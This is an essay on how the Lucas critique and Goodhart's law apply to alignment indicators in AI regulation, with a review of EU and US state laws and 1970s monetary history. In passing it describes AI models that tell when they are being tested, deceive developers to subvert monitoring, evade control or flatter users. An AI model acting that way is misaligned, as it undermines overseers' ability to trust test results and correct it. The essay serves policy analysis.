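# The Lucas critique and alignment indicators in AI regulation

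## What is an alignment indicator, and how do regulators use one?

The Lucas critique is named after the economist Robert Lucas, who put it forward in the 1970s, when economists were debating how governments should manage inflation and unemployment. Lucas argued that a statistical relation observed under one set of rules may not hold after the rules change, because the people whose choices produced it may choose differently. Suppose a head teacher notices that classes which borrow more library books read better, and starts giving prizes to the classes with the most loans. Loans rise, but only some pupils read more, while others return their books unopened. A class with two hundred loans may now read worse than a class with two hundred loans did before the prizes. AI regulators face a version of this problem. They cannot see directly whether an AI system is safe, so they rely on test results,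 audit findings and similar evidence, and much of their trust in that evidence comes from a time when little depended on it. Once good results earn a developer permission to sell, or bad ones lead to a fine, developers have a reason to get good results in whatever way is easiest, which may or may not make the system safer.

A regime is the set of rules and consequences under which developers act. Developer adaptation is any change in how a developer trains, selects, tests or reports on models because a result now carries consequences. Adaptation is improvement if it gets a better result by making the system safer, and gaming if it gets a better result without doing so. Under the Lucas critique, data from the old regime are a poor guide to the mix of gaming and improvement under the new one, but it doesn't follow that developers will mostly game.

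### Alignment, capability and real safety

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developers and the public intend. Its capability, by contrast, is what it can do when someone draws out its best performance. A model that can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software is capable. If a user asks it only to describe the flaw and it breaks into the bank's systems anyway, it is misaligned. Slight misalignment in a strong model may do more damage than severe misalignment in a weak one.

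Legislators tend to put capability and alignment together. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident, arising in one of several ways, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. One way is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is mostly a question of capability and who has access to it. Another is a model evading the control of its developer or user, which is a question of alignment. A cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight could involve either. New York and Illinois have enacted almost the same list, and a draft of the federal FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) contains a similar one.

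Regulators ultimately care about real safety, meaning how the system behaves in use, including where nobody is testing it. Nobody can observe this before release, partly because the use has not happened yet. Rare failures are also hard to detect by testing. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in a million conversations. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet at ten million conversations a day the released model would fail about ten times daily. In general, *n* independent trials without a failure rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. A clean run of 10,000 is therefore compatible with a rate of nearly three in 10,000, or almost 3,000 failures a day at the same volume.

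Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats the test conversations as a random sample of the real ones. Customers will connect the model to tools and data the testers didn't anticipate. Some models can also tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), which makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

So regulators and developers fall back on alignment indicators, which are observable measures that people take as evidence that an AI system will behave as its developers and the public intend. Behavioural tests are the most familiar kind. Testers put the model in a staged situation many times and count how often it deceives someone, flatters a user at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy) or takes an unauthorised action. In red-teaming, people or other models try to make the system misbehave, and testers record which attacks worked and how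 much effort they took. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a human reader or a second model can search that text for plans to deceive. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, for instance by training a small classifier, known as a probe, to detect patterns that accompany false statements.

Audit opinions and incident counts are more bureaucratic indicators. An auditor gives a professional judgement on whether a company followed certain procedures, which bears on the model's behaviour only if those procedures were good. Incident counts record what went wrong in actual use, so they reflect real safety more closely than any staged test, but they arrive late and cover only what somebody noticed and reported.

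### What the rules require

As of early October 2026, the main EU and US rules for developers of the largest models, including those enacted but not yet in force, require developers to evaluate, disclose and report, and one also requires an audit. None of them makes release conditional on an alignment test score.

| Rule | Timing | Main duties | What can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the safety chapter of its Code of Practice | Code published July 2025; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Risk assessment and mitigation before a model goes on the market | Risk that the provider itself judges unacceptable |
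| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, report at release, incident reports | No test result; the report must be out by release day |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; state agency has until January 2028 to set up the scheme | None for developers; audits are optional | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much as in SB 53, with faster incident reports | A missing disclosure statement |
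| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statement from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | A missing disclosure statement or unpaid fee |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary commitments | Nothing in law |

The European rules come closest to a release condition. The AI Act places special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats model evaluations as integral throughout a model's life. The law firm Kennedys advises that a full assessment of systemic risk should be completed before the model goes on the market. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must repeat the cycle of assessment and mitigation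 until every identified risk is acceptable. Loss of control is one of four risks they must always assess, along with weapons, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation. They must also examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

Evidence about alignment can therefore delay a release in Europe. But the provider writes the framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable, giving its reasons. The Code sets no common alignment test or pass mark.

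The AI Act is stricter about AI systems for recruitment, credit scoring and other sensitive uses. Once the relevant duties apply, these systems will have to pass conformity assessments of their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, though none of these measures a system's tendency to deceive or to act without authority. Tlaie (2024), in *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks*, worried that developers would aim to meet the Act's compliance requirements instead of making their systems safe, much as an AI system can exploit a measurable stand-in for its real goal. This is the Lucas critique's concern in different terms. Tlaie supports the worry with analogy and imagined scenarios, not with evidence of how any firm has responded to the Act.

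In the United States, the states have moved first, and California's SB 53 set the pattern. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but does not require any particular results, so a company can satisfy the disclosure duty by honestly summarising an alarming result.

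SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes one kind of misaligned behaviour, in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Because these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, a company that monitors its models less closely will tend to have fewer incidents to report. A low count could therefore reflect either well-behaved models or poor monitoring.

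California's newer law, SB 813, concerns the auditors. Under the enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's bill-tracking site as *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risk. Applicants must name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so alignment tests could well enter the system here. The statute explicitly says that an audit is not a condition of developing or deploying a model, and a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, and that may be reason enough for a company to want one.

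New York is the most instructive case because its legislature at one stage passed a condition on release. According to the National Law Review's summary, the RAISE Act of 2025 barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, also required developers to describe in detail how they tested for that risk, including the risk that a model would evade their control. A bad alignment finding could therefore have kept a model off the market. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, told TechSpective (2025) that "if their testing shows an unreasonable risk, they can't release that model."

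The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a disclosure law close to California's. A large developer still needs a current disclosure statement to deploy a model in New York, but the listed contents of that statement are names, addresses, owners and contact details, so poor results on alignment tests would not prevent a developer from filing a complete one.

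Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws on verification by requiring a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins observed in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the rest of the law largely tracks those two. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley interprets the audit requirement as a move away from relying on what developers say about themselves.

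Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Under fairly strict independence rules, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor also gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor's opinion covers only the company's conduct, so a company that had followed a weak framework exactly could truthfully be given a clean report.

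Congress has considered a tougher measure. Biometric Update described a bill that would ban developers from deploying covered models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Even this bill would not require a model to reach a given score.

### How developers' own frameworks turn indicators into decisions

Legislators have mostly declined to set a pass mark, but developers can set their own. A safety framework is a company's written account of which dangers it will look for in its models, how it will measure them and what it will do about the results. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for one. Under the template, the company identifies and analyses risks, then makes a "risk acceptance determination", in which it uses its measurements to make a decision about a product. The template also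 covers safety and security mitigations, standards for evaluations and monitoring after release.

In a hypothetical but realistic rule, a company promises not to release any model that takes unauthorised actions in more than one in 1,000 staged tasks, unless it first adds extra monitoring. The company tests a model on 20,000 tasks and counts 26 unauthorised actions, a rate of 1.3 in 1,000. Without the rule, this rate would only be something for the company's researchers to look into, but the rule means it can delay the launch. Everyone whose plans depend on the launch date therefore has an interest in seeing the rate fall to one in 1,000 or lower.

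The company also controls nearly every part of this procedure. It chose the behaviour to count, wrote the tasks and set the limit, and it can change the limit later. The three state laws restrict such changes only lightly, by requiring a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The laws also do not require an alignment limit. Their thresholds concern capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They address alignment mainly by separately requiring the company to describe how it manages risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

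Once a company has adopted a limit, though, the law can make it enforceable. New York's amended act allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. An alignment score can therefore have legal consequences even if no legislator chose it. The provision also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since vague ones are harder to break.

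The Lucas critique therefore already applies to part of the present system. Compliance audits, incident reports and self-imposed limits carry consequences now or will within about 15 months, and developers can adapt to each of them. It is uncertain how much they will adapt, because fines of a few million dollars are small for companies with revenues above $500 million, though a delayed launch or a lost lawsuit may matter more. For statutory pass marks for alignment, the critique concerns future rules. Such rules are plausible, since New York briefly enacted a ban that could have depended on a developer's own tests.

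The disclosure laws also make the warning more pressing, because they generate the data a later legislature would use. California already requires summaries of risk assessments with each major release, and Illinois calls for them in machine-readable form so that outsiders can check developers' claims more easily. After a few years, officials may be able to see which test results tended to go with few incidents. A natural next step would be to set a threshold based on those results and prohibit the release of any model that falls short. But all of those results will have been produced when no American statute made a model's release depend on its score.

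## Where does the argument come from?

The argument has two modern origins, both in monetary economics in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that statistical relations between money and the rest of the economy were failing soon after central banks began to rely on them. He made a joking remark about this, which others later turned into Goodhart's law. Lucas reached his critique through economic theory, while Goodhart's observation came from a single episode, which is unusually well documented because the Bank published its equations beforehand and tested them afterwards.

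### The Bank of England's money equations

In the 1960s most officials at the Bank thought that the quantity of money mattered much less than taxes and public spending. Monetarist economists, led by Milton Friedman, disagreed, arguing that the amount of money people want to hold depends in a predictable way on incomes, prices and interest rates. The dispute became practical after Britain devalued the pound in 1967 and borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, which used a prediction of this kind to set limits on British credit. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. He and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, reported in 1970 that the relation looked quite stable.

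The Bank's equations had roughly this form, where M is the money people hold, Y is real income, P is the price level, r is an interest rate and ln is the natural logarithm:

ln M(t) = b₀ + b₁ ln Y(t) + b₂ ln P(t) + b₃ ln(1 + r(t)) + γ ln M(t−1)

The last term allows for people's delay in adjusting their bank balances. In one version, b₁ was 0.162 and γ was 0.641. A 1 per cent rise in real income therefore raised money holdings by about 0.16 per cent in the same quarter and by 0.162/(1 − 0.641), or 0.45 per cent, in the long run.

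Bank of England economists fitted separate equations for narrow money (M1), roughly cash and current accounts, and broad money (M3), which also includes deposits that earn interest. These equations were reduced-form relations, meaning correlations estimated from the data of one regime, with no model of the choices that produced them. They included nothing about how banks set deposit rates. Under the rules of the time, the main banks had little to decide, because their cartel fixed the standard deposit rate at two percentage points below the Bank's own rate and, for most of the period since 1939, the authorities had also limited how much they could lend. In 1972 another Bank economist, Lionel Price, concluded that equations of this type were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy."

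By then, a reform called Competition and Credit Control, which the Bank announced in May 1971 and put into effect that September, had already abolished both the lending ceilings and the cartel. From then on, the authorities meant to influence credit mainly through interest rates. The Bank used the stable money equation, which had been estimated under the old controls, as one argument for the reform. If people's demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, officials could move rates and do without ceilings.

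Some people at the Bank saw the danger. In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) quotes a note he wrote in February 1971, warning that M3 would mislead the Bank after the reform because money would move between different kinds of asset in unpredictable amounts. He recommended watching M1 instead. The paper that went to the Treasury toned down this advice. It also included the reassuring inference that removing the lending ceilings should not have much effect on M3, because introducing them had had no statistically significant effect. But the data behind that inference came entirely from years when the cartel was in place, and the reform was going to abolish the cartel as well.

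### The test of 1974

The Bank published the results three years later in Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974). Hacche fitted equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict each of the next ten quarters. If an equation was still valid, only about one error in twenty should have been significant, meaning larger than two standard errors. The M3 equation predicted too little money in nine of the ten quarters, and eight of those errors were significant. The M1 equation made only two significant errors. Over the period, M1 grew by about 20 per cent, M3 by about 75 per cent and companies' holdings of broad money by about 100 per cent. The test was fairly lenient, because Hacche gave the equations the previous quarter's true money stock each time, which stopped errors from accumulating.

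Hacche blamed the reform for most of the failure. Banks could now compete for large deposits, partly by issuing certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed term. The value of certificates held by companies and other private holders outside the banks rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million in fifteen months. Competition sometimes pushed the interest rate on large deposits above the rate at which the best corporate customers could borrow. A company that borrowed £1 million at 10 per cent and redeposited it at 11 per cent would earn £10,000 a year. M3 would rise by £1 million, although nobody had produced or spent anything more.

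The old data could not have shown how large this effect would be. As Goodhart points out, the cartel had kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant, and no statistical method can estimate the effect of something that never varied. The alignment test results that the disclosure laws are now generating may have the same defect.

Hacche allowed that the equations might instead have left out important variables or had the wrong coefficients from the start. The Bank's own estimates give some reason to suspect this. Price's 1972 equations put the long-run effect on M3 of a 1 per cent rise in income at about 1.8 or 2.5 per cent, depending on which interest rate he included. Hacche's figure, from revised data and a different method, was 0.45 per cent. Some critics blamed lax policy during the boom of 1972 and 1973. Still, a general error or a general boom would not easily explain why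 M1 stayed close to its predicted path while M3 did not. Canada had also abolished its bankers' cartel in 1967, and its money stock then behaved similarly.

When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit for the period after the reform, his M3 equation fitted the data up to the end of 1972 much better. It also forecast the next five quarters better, though it now tended to predict too much money. He warned that an equation whose data included only five quarters under the new rules might be describing a transition. He concluded more generally that nobody should count on money equations to stay stable when the regulations affecting banks change.

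The M3 relation broke when the rules changed, which is not quite the same as breaking because officials had made M3 a target. For most of the ten quarters, the Bank watched M3 as an indicator and did not control it directly. *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (Needham, 2011) describes how M3 gradually moved from being an "indicator" to an "intermediate variable". The government did not publish a target for money growth until 1976.

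Direct pressure on M3 began at the end of 1973, when the Bank, on Goodhart's advice, introduced the corset, a scheme that penalised banks for taking on too many additional interest-bearing deposits. Needham quotes an internal note that gives containing M3 as the scheme's prime objective. In the next quarter, Hacche's original M3 equation overpredicted the money stock for the only time in the test. But the error was small and industry was on short-time working that quarter, so it would be rash to attribute it to the corset. The episode is therefore good evidence that a change of rules can break a relation, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of targeting itself.

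### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the Reserve Bank of Australia invited Goodhart to a conference in Sydney. His paper, which he later reprinted as a chapter of a book, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), reviewed Britain's "troublesome" experience since the reform. In it he proposed Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes."

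In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line and says that, unlike the Lucas critique, it was based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He had observed that money equations had broken down in many countries by 1975, usually worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen to target.

This pattern is suggestive because it links the failure to the choice of target more directly than the British figures do. But central banks chose the measure with the most stable record up to that date. The most stable of several measures usually owes part of its record to luck, so it will tend to perform worse later even if nobody changes their behaviour. Goodhart also acknowledges that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 would have damaged the equations anyway, though these events do not explain as easily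 why the chosen measures suffered most.

Most people know Goodhart's law in a version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good one once somebody makes it a target. Her wording is more memorable but loses some useful detail. Goodhart was writing about regularities, meaning relations between two things. M3 remained a reasonable count of the money in British bank accounts throughout the 1970s, but it stopped being a reliable guide to incomes and, through them, to inflation. Goodhart also said only that regularities "tend" to collapse, a qualification missing from Strathern's version and from one of his own later paraphrases.

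In the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart thinks his law captures the core of the Lucas critique, which is that people adjust their behaviour to meet a target, but he considers it somewhat more general because the authorities adjust too. Once officials, including regulators, have announced a target, they want to be seen to reach it. They may change their own conduct to produce the right number, or tolerate manipulation they have noticed because the manipulated figure lets them claim success.

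### Lucas's general argument

Goodhart described a pattern but had no theory to explain it. Lucas supplied one in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which criticized the large statistical models that economists were using to advise governments. Many of these models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas thought the models were good at short-term forecasting but useless for comparing policies.

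He began by writing down what such models have in common:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, including output, prices and employment, x is the policies and other outside forces acting on it, and e is random shocks. The function F describes how next period's economy follows from this period's, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. To compare two tax policies, an economist would estimate θ, feed each policy into the model as a different series of values for x, and see which led to the better predicted outcome.

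This procedure works only if θ is the same under both policies. Lucas argued that in general it cannot be, because θ summarises people's decision rules, and sensible decision rules depend on what people expect. For example, firms decide whether to build a factory partly by guessing future taxes. If the government changes the way it sets taxes, and firms notice, their guesses will change and so will the number of factories they build at any given tax rate. An economist who holds θ fixed in effect assumes that people's expectations about policy stay the same when policy changes.

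One of Lucas's examples concerns household spending. Suppose a household spends a fixed share of what it regards as its lasting income, and its actual income varies from year to year. When income rises, the household waits to see whether the rise will last, so its spending increases gradually. An economist who observes it for long enough can fit an accurate equation to this behaviour. If the government then announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year, the household knows the money will keep coming and raises its spending straight away, but the equation still predicts a gradual increase. The error eventually disappears if the supplement is constant, but Lucas shows that it never does if the supplement grows steadily.

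He proposed replacing the standard model with a pair of equations:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

The new symbol λ describes the rule by which the government sets policy, and η covers random departures from that rule. A change in λ affects the economy by changing both the policies people experience and θ, but the standard method accounts only for the change in policies. Economists call a relation structural if it stays the same when the regime changes, at least for a stated class of changes. In Lucas's notation, a structural parameter does not vary with λ. Economists need to estimate how θ depends on λ, and data from a single regime are not normally enough because λ is constant throughout.

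Lucas wrote that nearly everything in his essay was already implicit in the work of Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight, and he credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with anticipating his criticisms. Ragnar Frisch had set out the logic in 1938, and in 1944 Trygve Haavelmo discussed the "autonomy" of economic relations, meaning roughly their ability to survive changes elsewhere in the system. Lucas's contribution was to apply the argument to the models governments were using and to show with worked examples that the errors could be large.

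### A tax credit that comes and goes

Lucas's best numerical example is the investment tax credit, which lets a company deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Governments used the credit to encourage investment during slumps. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated its effects in 1967 using a method that treated every change in the credit as permanent. But a credit used this way is supposed to be temporary, so that companies hurry to buy equipment before it ends.

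Expectations matter so much because equipment has a resale value. A machine might cost $100, wear out by 15 per cent a year and be financed at 14 per cent annual interest. Without a credit, holding it for a year costs $114 (the price plus a year's interest) minus the $85 that the remaining 85 per cent is worth at the end, or $29. If the government introduces a permanent 10 per cent credit, the company pays $90, or $102.60 with interest. But next year's buyers will also be able to get new machines for $90, so what is left of this one will be worth only 85 per cent of $90, or $76.50. Holding the machine then costs $26.10, so the credit saves the company only $2.90.

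If the company expects the credit to disappear next year, it still pays $90, but what remains of the machine will be worth $85. The cost of holding it for the year falls to $17.60. Even in a year without the credit, a company that thinks one may be coming has a reason to wait, because the credit would reduce the value of any machine it bought today.

| What companies expect | Cost in a year without the credit | Cost in a year with the credit | Difference |
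|---|---|---|---|
| The credit is permanent once introduced, and nobody foresees it | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| The credit is off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| The credit is on and off in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment companies want changes in proportion to this cost. Switching on a credit that alternates every year therefore has about 7 times the effect of switching on a permanent one ($19.90/$2.90). In the case Lucas considered more realistic, where the credit is available for one year after an average of five years without it, the ratio is about 4.5. The dollar figures leave out the tax on profits, which affects all three differences equally.

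His general formula gives the same results. Let r be the cost of capital and δ the rate at which equipment wears out. Let q be the chance that a credit will be introduced next year if there is none now, and p the chance that an existing credit will continue. The effect of switching the credit on is then proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

For a permanent, unforeseen credit, q is 0 and p is 1, so the expression reduces to r + δ, or 0.29. For the alternating credit, q is 1 and p is 0, which gives 2 + r − δ, or 1.99. In the realistic case q is 1/5 and p is 0, which gives 1.31.

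These figures come from a simplified model, and Lucas offered them only as orders of magnitude. He assumed companies reach their desired stock of equipment within a year, and he thought a better treatment of delays would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat. The ratios also compare years with and without the credit under an established policy, not the periods before and after the policy was adopted. To judge the credit the United States introduced in 1962, an economist would have to know what rule companies thought the government was following, and since the policy was new, there may have been no way to find out.

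In this case the old method predicted an effect several times too small, although Lucas's point is often taken to mean that policies work less well than the old data suggest. The critique is that people's response will change, and predicting the direction of that change requires a model of the people responding.

### The Phillips curve

Lucas's third example, and the one governments cared about most, was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In *Lucas Critique*, Ljungqvist (2018) cites the belief that this curve offered governments a structural trade-off as a classic example of the mistake.

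In Lucas's model, sellers respond to changes in the price of their own goods relative to other prices, but they cannot observe other prices directly. A baker, for example, might find that bread is selling for 5 per cent more than she expected. She should bake more if demand for bread has risen. But if all prices have risen by 5 per cent, her flour and rent will cost more too, and she has no reason to bake more than usual. She has to guess how much of the increase comes from each cause, and her best guess depends on how much each usually varies.

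Let τ² be the variance of relative prices, such as the price of bread compared with other goods, and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expect. The baker should attribute a fraction θ of the surprise to the bread market, where

θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

If she raises output by β per cent for each 1 per cent rise in her relative price, an unexpected 1 per cent rise in the price of bread will lead her to bake θβ per cent more. When the general price level rises unexpectedly, every seller makes the same partial mistake. For the whole economy, then, with y now standing for the logarithm of output and p for that of the general price level,

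y = normal output + θβ(p − expected p)

The slope of the trade-off between surprise inflation and output is θβ. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable, because it reflects technology and people's willingness to work more now and less later. But θ depends on σ², which depends on how erratically the government manages demand.

Suppose that β is 1, that relative prices have a standard deviation of 2 per cent and that the general price level has one of 1 per cent. Then θ is 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8, and a surprise inflation of 5 per cent raises output by 4 per cent. If the government exploits this by creating surprise inflation whenever it wants more output, and the standard deviation of the general price level rises to 4 per cent as a result, θ falls to 4/(16 + 4), or 0.2. Sellers have learned that a higher price usually means general inflation, so the same 5 per cent surprise now raises output by only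 1 per cent.

A steady policy of higher inflation fails for a different reason. Suppose that inflation has averaged 2 per cent and that, with θβ at 0.8, output has been 1.6 per cent above normal in years when inflation reached 4 per cent. An economist could fit a stable curve to these data. But if the government then aims for 4 per cent every year, people will come to expect 4 per cent, the difference between actual and expected prices will vanish, and output will return to normal. The whole curve will have shifted without changing its slope. Lucas observed that the Phillips curves of his day had roughly forecast the first phase of the early 1970s inflation, but not the adverse shift in the curve that followed.

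### Why good forecasts did not vindicate the models

Lucas argued that the models' success at forecasting had no bearing on whether they could evaluate policies. He accepted the obvious defense of the models, which was that their forecasts for the next few quarters were often good and were improving.

Lucas's evidence was how forecasters behaved. If the parameters θ were fixed, forecasters should have used all the available data, and their estimates should have become steadily more precise. But they rarely used data from before 1947, although annual series went back to 1929, and they often re-estimated their equations. When a model had been predicting too high for several quarters, they lowered its intercept by the average recent error. Lucas thought these habits were sensible, but they implied that the parameters kept changing.

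He compared this practice to a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which θ drifts at random:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ξ(t+1)

Each ξ is a small, independent shock. If its standard deviation is 0.05 per quarter, the forecaster's uncertainty about next quarter's θ is small, and he can correct for the drift as new data arrive. After 100 quarters without correction, the standard deviation of the accumulated drift is 0.5, ten times as large, and it keeps growing without limit. Short-term forecasts can therefore be accurate while long-term comparisons between policies are worthless. Lucas suspected that part of the drift came from people gradually adapting to changes in policy and other conditions. If so, a deliberate change of policy would move θ systematically.

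Lucas also did not think that economists could escape the problem by looking only a few quarters ahead after a policy change, because some changes alter behaviour immediately. If the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for instance, households that know it will end soon will keep spending much as before, so the share of their after-tax income that they spend jumps at once.

### How much people need to know

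The argument seems to require people to understand what the government is doing, and Lucas admitted that they often don't. When policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out gradually, and their response may be impossible to predict from past data. When the government announces and explains a new rule, economists have some hope of predicting the response, because they and the public are working from the same information. Lucas concluded that officials who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take the public into their confidence. His claim is about what economists can predict, and he said he had no proof that fixed rules produce better results than case-by-case judgement.

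Goodhart has been more sceptical about how well people forecast. In *Whither Now?* he accepts that people will not repeat the same systematic error for ever, but he calls the idea that everybody knows the true model of the economy ridiculous. He argues that people learn largely from one another, which can lead to herding and sudden shifts in behaviour that a model of well-informed individuals would miss.

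This objection weakens Lucas's numbers more than his general conclusion. The ratios of 7 and 4.5 depend on the assumption that companies know the exact odds of the tax credit appearing and disappearing. But the old estimates would be wrong even if companies only noticed that the credit was temporary and bought their machines before it ended.

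## How does the argument carry over to AI developers?

Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique lead to different advice for an AI regulator. Suppose a legislature proposes to allow the release of only those models that have a low deception rate in tests, because such models have so far caused few incidents. Goodhart's law is a good reason to suspect that this relation won't last, but the legislature can't use it to work out how badly the relation will fail or what to do about it.

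Lucas's argument about decision rules explains why the relation between deception scores and incidents would change. The relation depends on how developers train, select and test their models, and these choices depend on what a good score is worth to them. The argument also suggests a remedy, which is to model how developers make these choices and work out what they would choose under the new rule.

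Lucas's argument also differs from Goodhart's law in scope. It covers any policy change that matters to the people making the decisions, whereas Goodhart's law concerns pressure on the regularity itself. If California cut its deadline for incident reports from 15 days to New York's 72 hours, companies might report cases they would otherwise have had time to investigate and dismiss. The incident count would rise even though the models were no worse and nobody had made the count a target. Lucas's argument also allows a relation to become stronger instead of collapsing. In his tax-credit example, the true response was several times stronger than the old estimate, and an alignment indicator could likewise become more informative under a new rule.

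### Four ways for a proxy to fail

People now use "Goodhart's law" for several problems, only some of which involve anyone adapting to the measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its relation to the goal. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Type | What breaks the relation | Possible AI example | Must anyone adapt? |
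|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing good luck | The best of fifty models on a test was probably lucky as well as safe | No |
| Extremal | Scores move outside the range in which the relation held | Among clumsy models, fewer detected lies mean fewer lies, but among very capable ones they may mean better lies | No |
| Causal | The regulator's own action changes what produces the score | An agency requires the same output filter on every system, and test results come to reflect the filter | No, the regulator's action is enough |
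| Adversarial | Somebody with different goals acts on the score | A developer trains its model on questions that resemble the test | Yes |

Regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is predictable, so a regulator can allow for it using old data. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the relation between measured wind and damage changes just when the damage is greatest. Their example of causal failure is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind.

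Their adversarial type includes the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the basic version, a regulator rewards a high score, and somebody finds a cause of high scores that had been constant or unnoticed. The British money episode partly fits, because the cartel had kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant, but the Bank of England hadn't offered anyone a reward for raising M3.

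Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Lucas originally discussed. Goodhart's evidence seems to mix regressional failure, which arose because central banks chose the most stable money measure, with real changes in behaviour. Lucas's argument always requires somebody to adapt, so it belongs with the adversarial type, if any. The word "adversarial" is misleading, though, because a household that spends a permanent income supplement straight away has its own goals, as AI developers do, but isn't working against anyone.

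### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how adaptation affects an indicator. It extends the model in Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), in which everything people do to raise their score is gaming. This version also allows for improvement. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes the same distinction between improvement and gaming for people facing automated decisions.

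Let *s* be the real safety of a developer's system, on a scale where the average developer scores 0 and the variance across developers is 1. The alignment indicator is

x = s + e

where *e* is the luck of the test, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25, and is unrelated to *s*. At first nothing depends on *x*. If a regulator could observe both quantities and fitted a straight line to predict safety from the indicator, the slope would be the covariance of *s* and *x* divided by the variance of *x*, which is 1/1.25, or 0.80. The correlation would be 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The expected safety of a developer that scores 1 is therefore 0.80. The missing 0.20 is regressional failure, and the line already allows for it.

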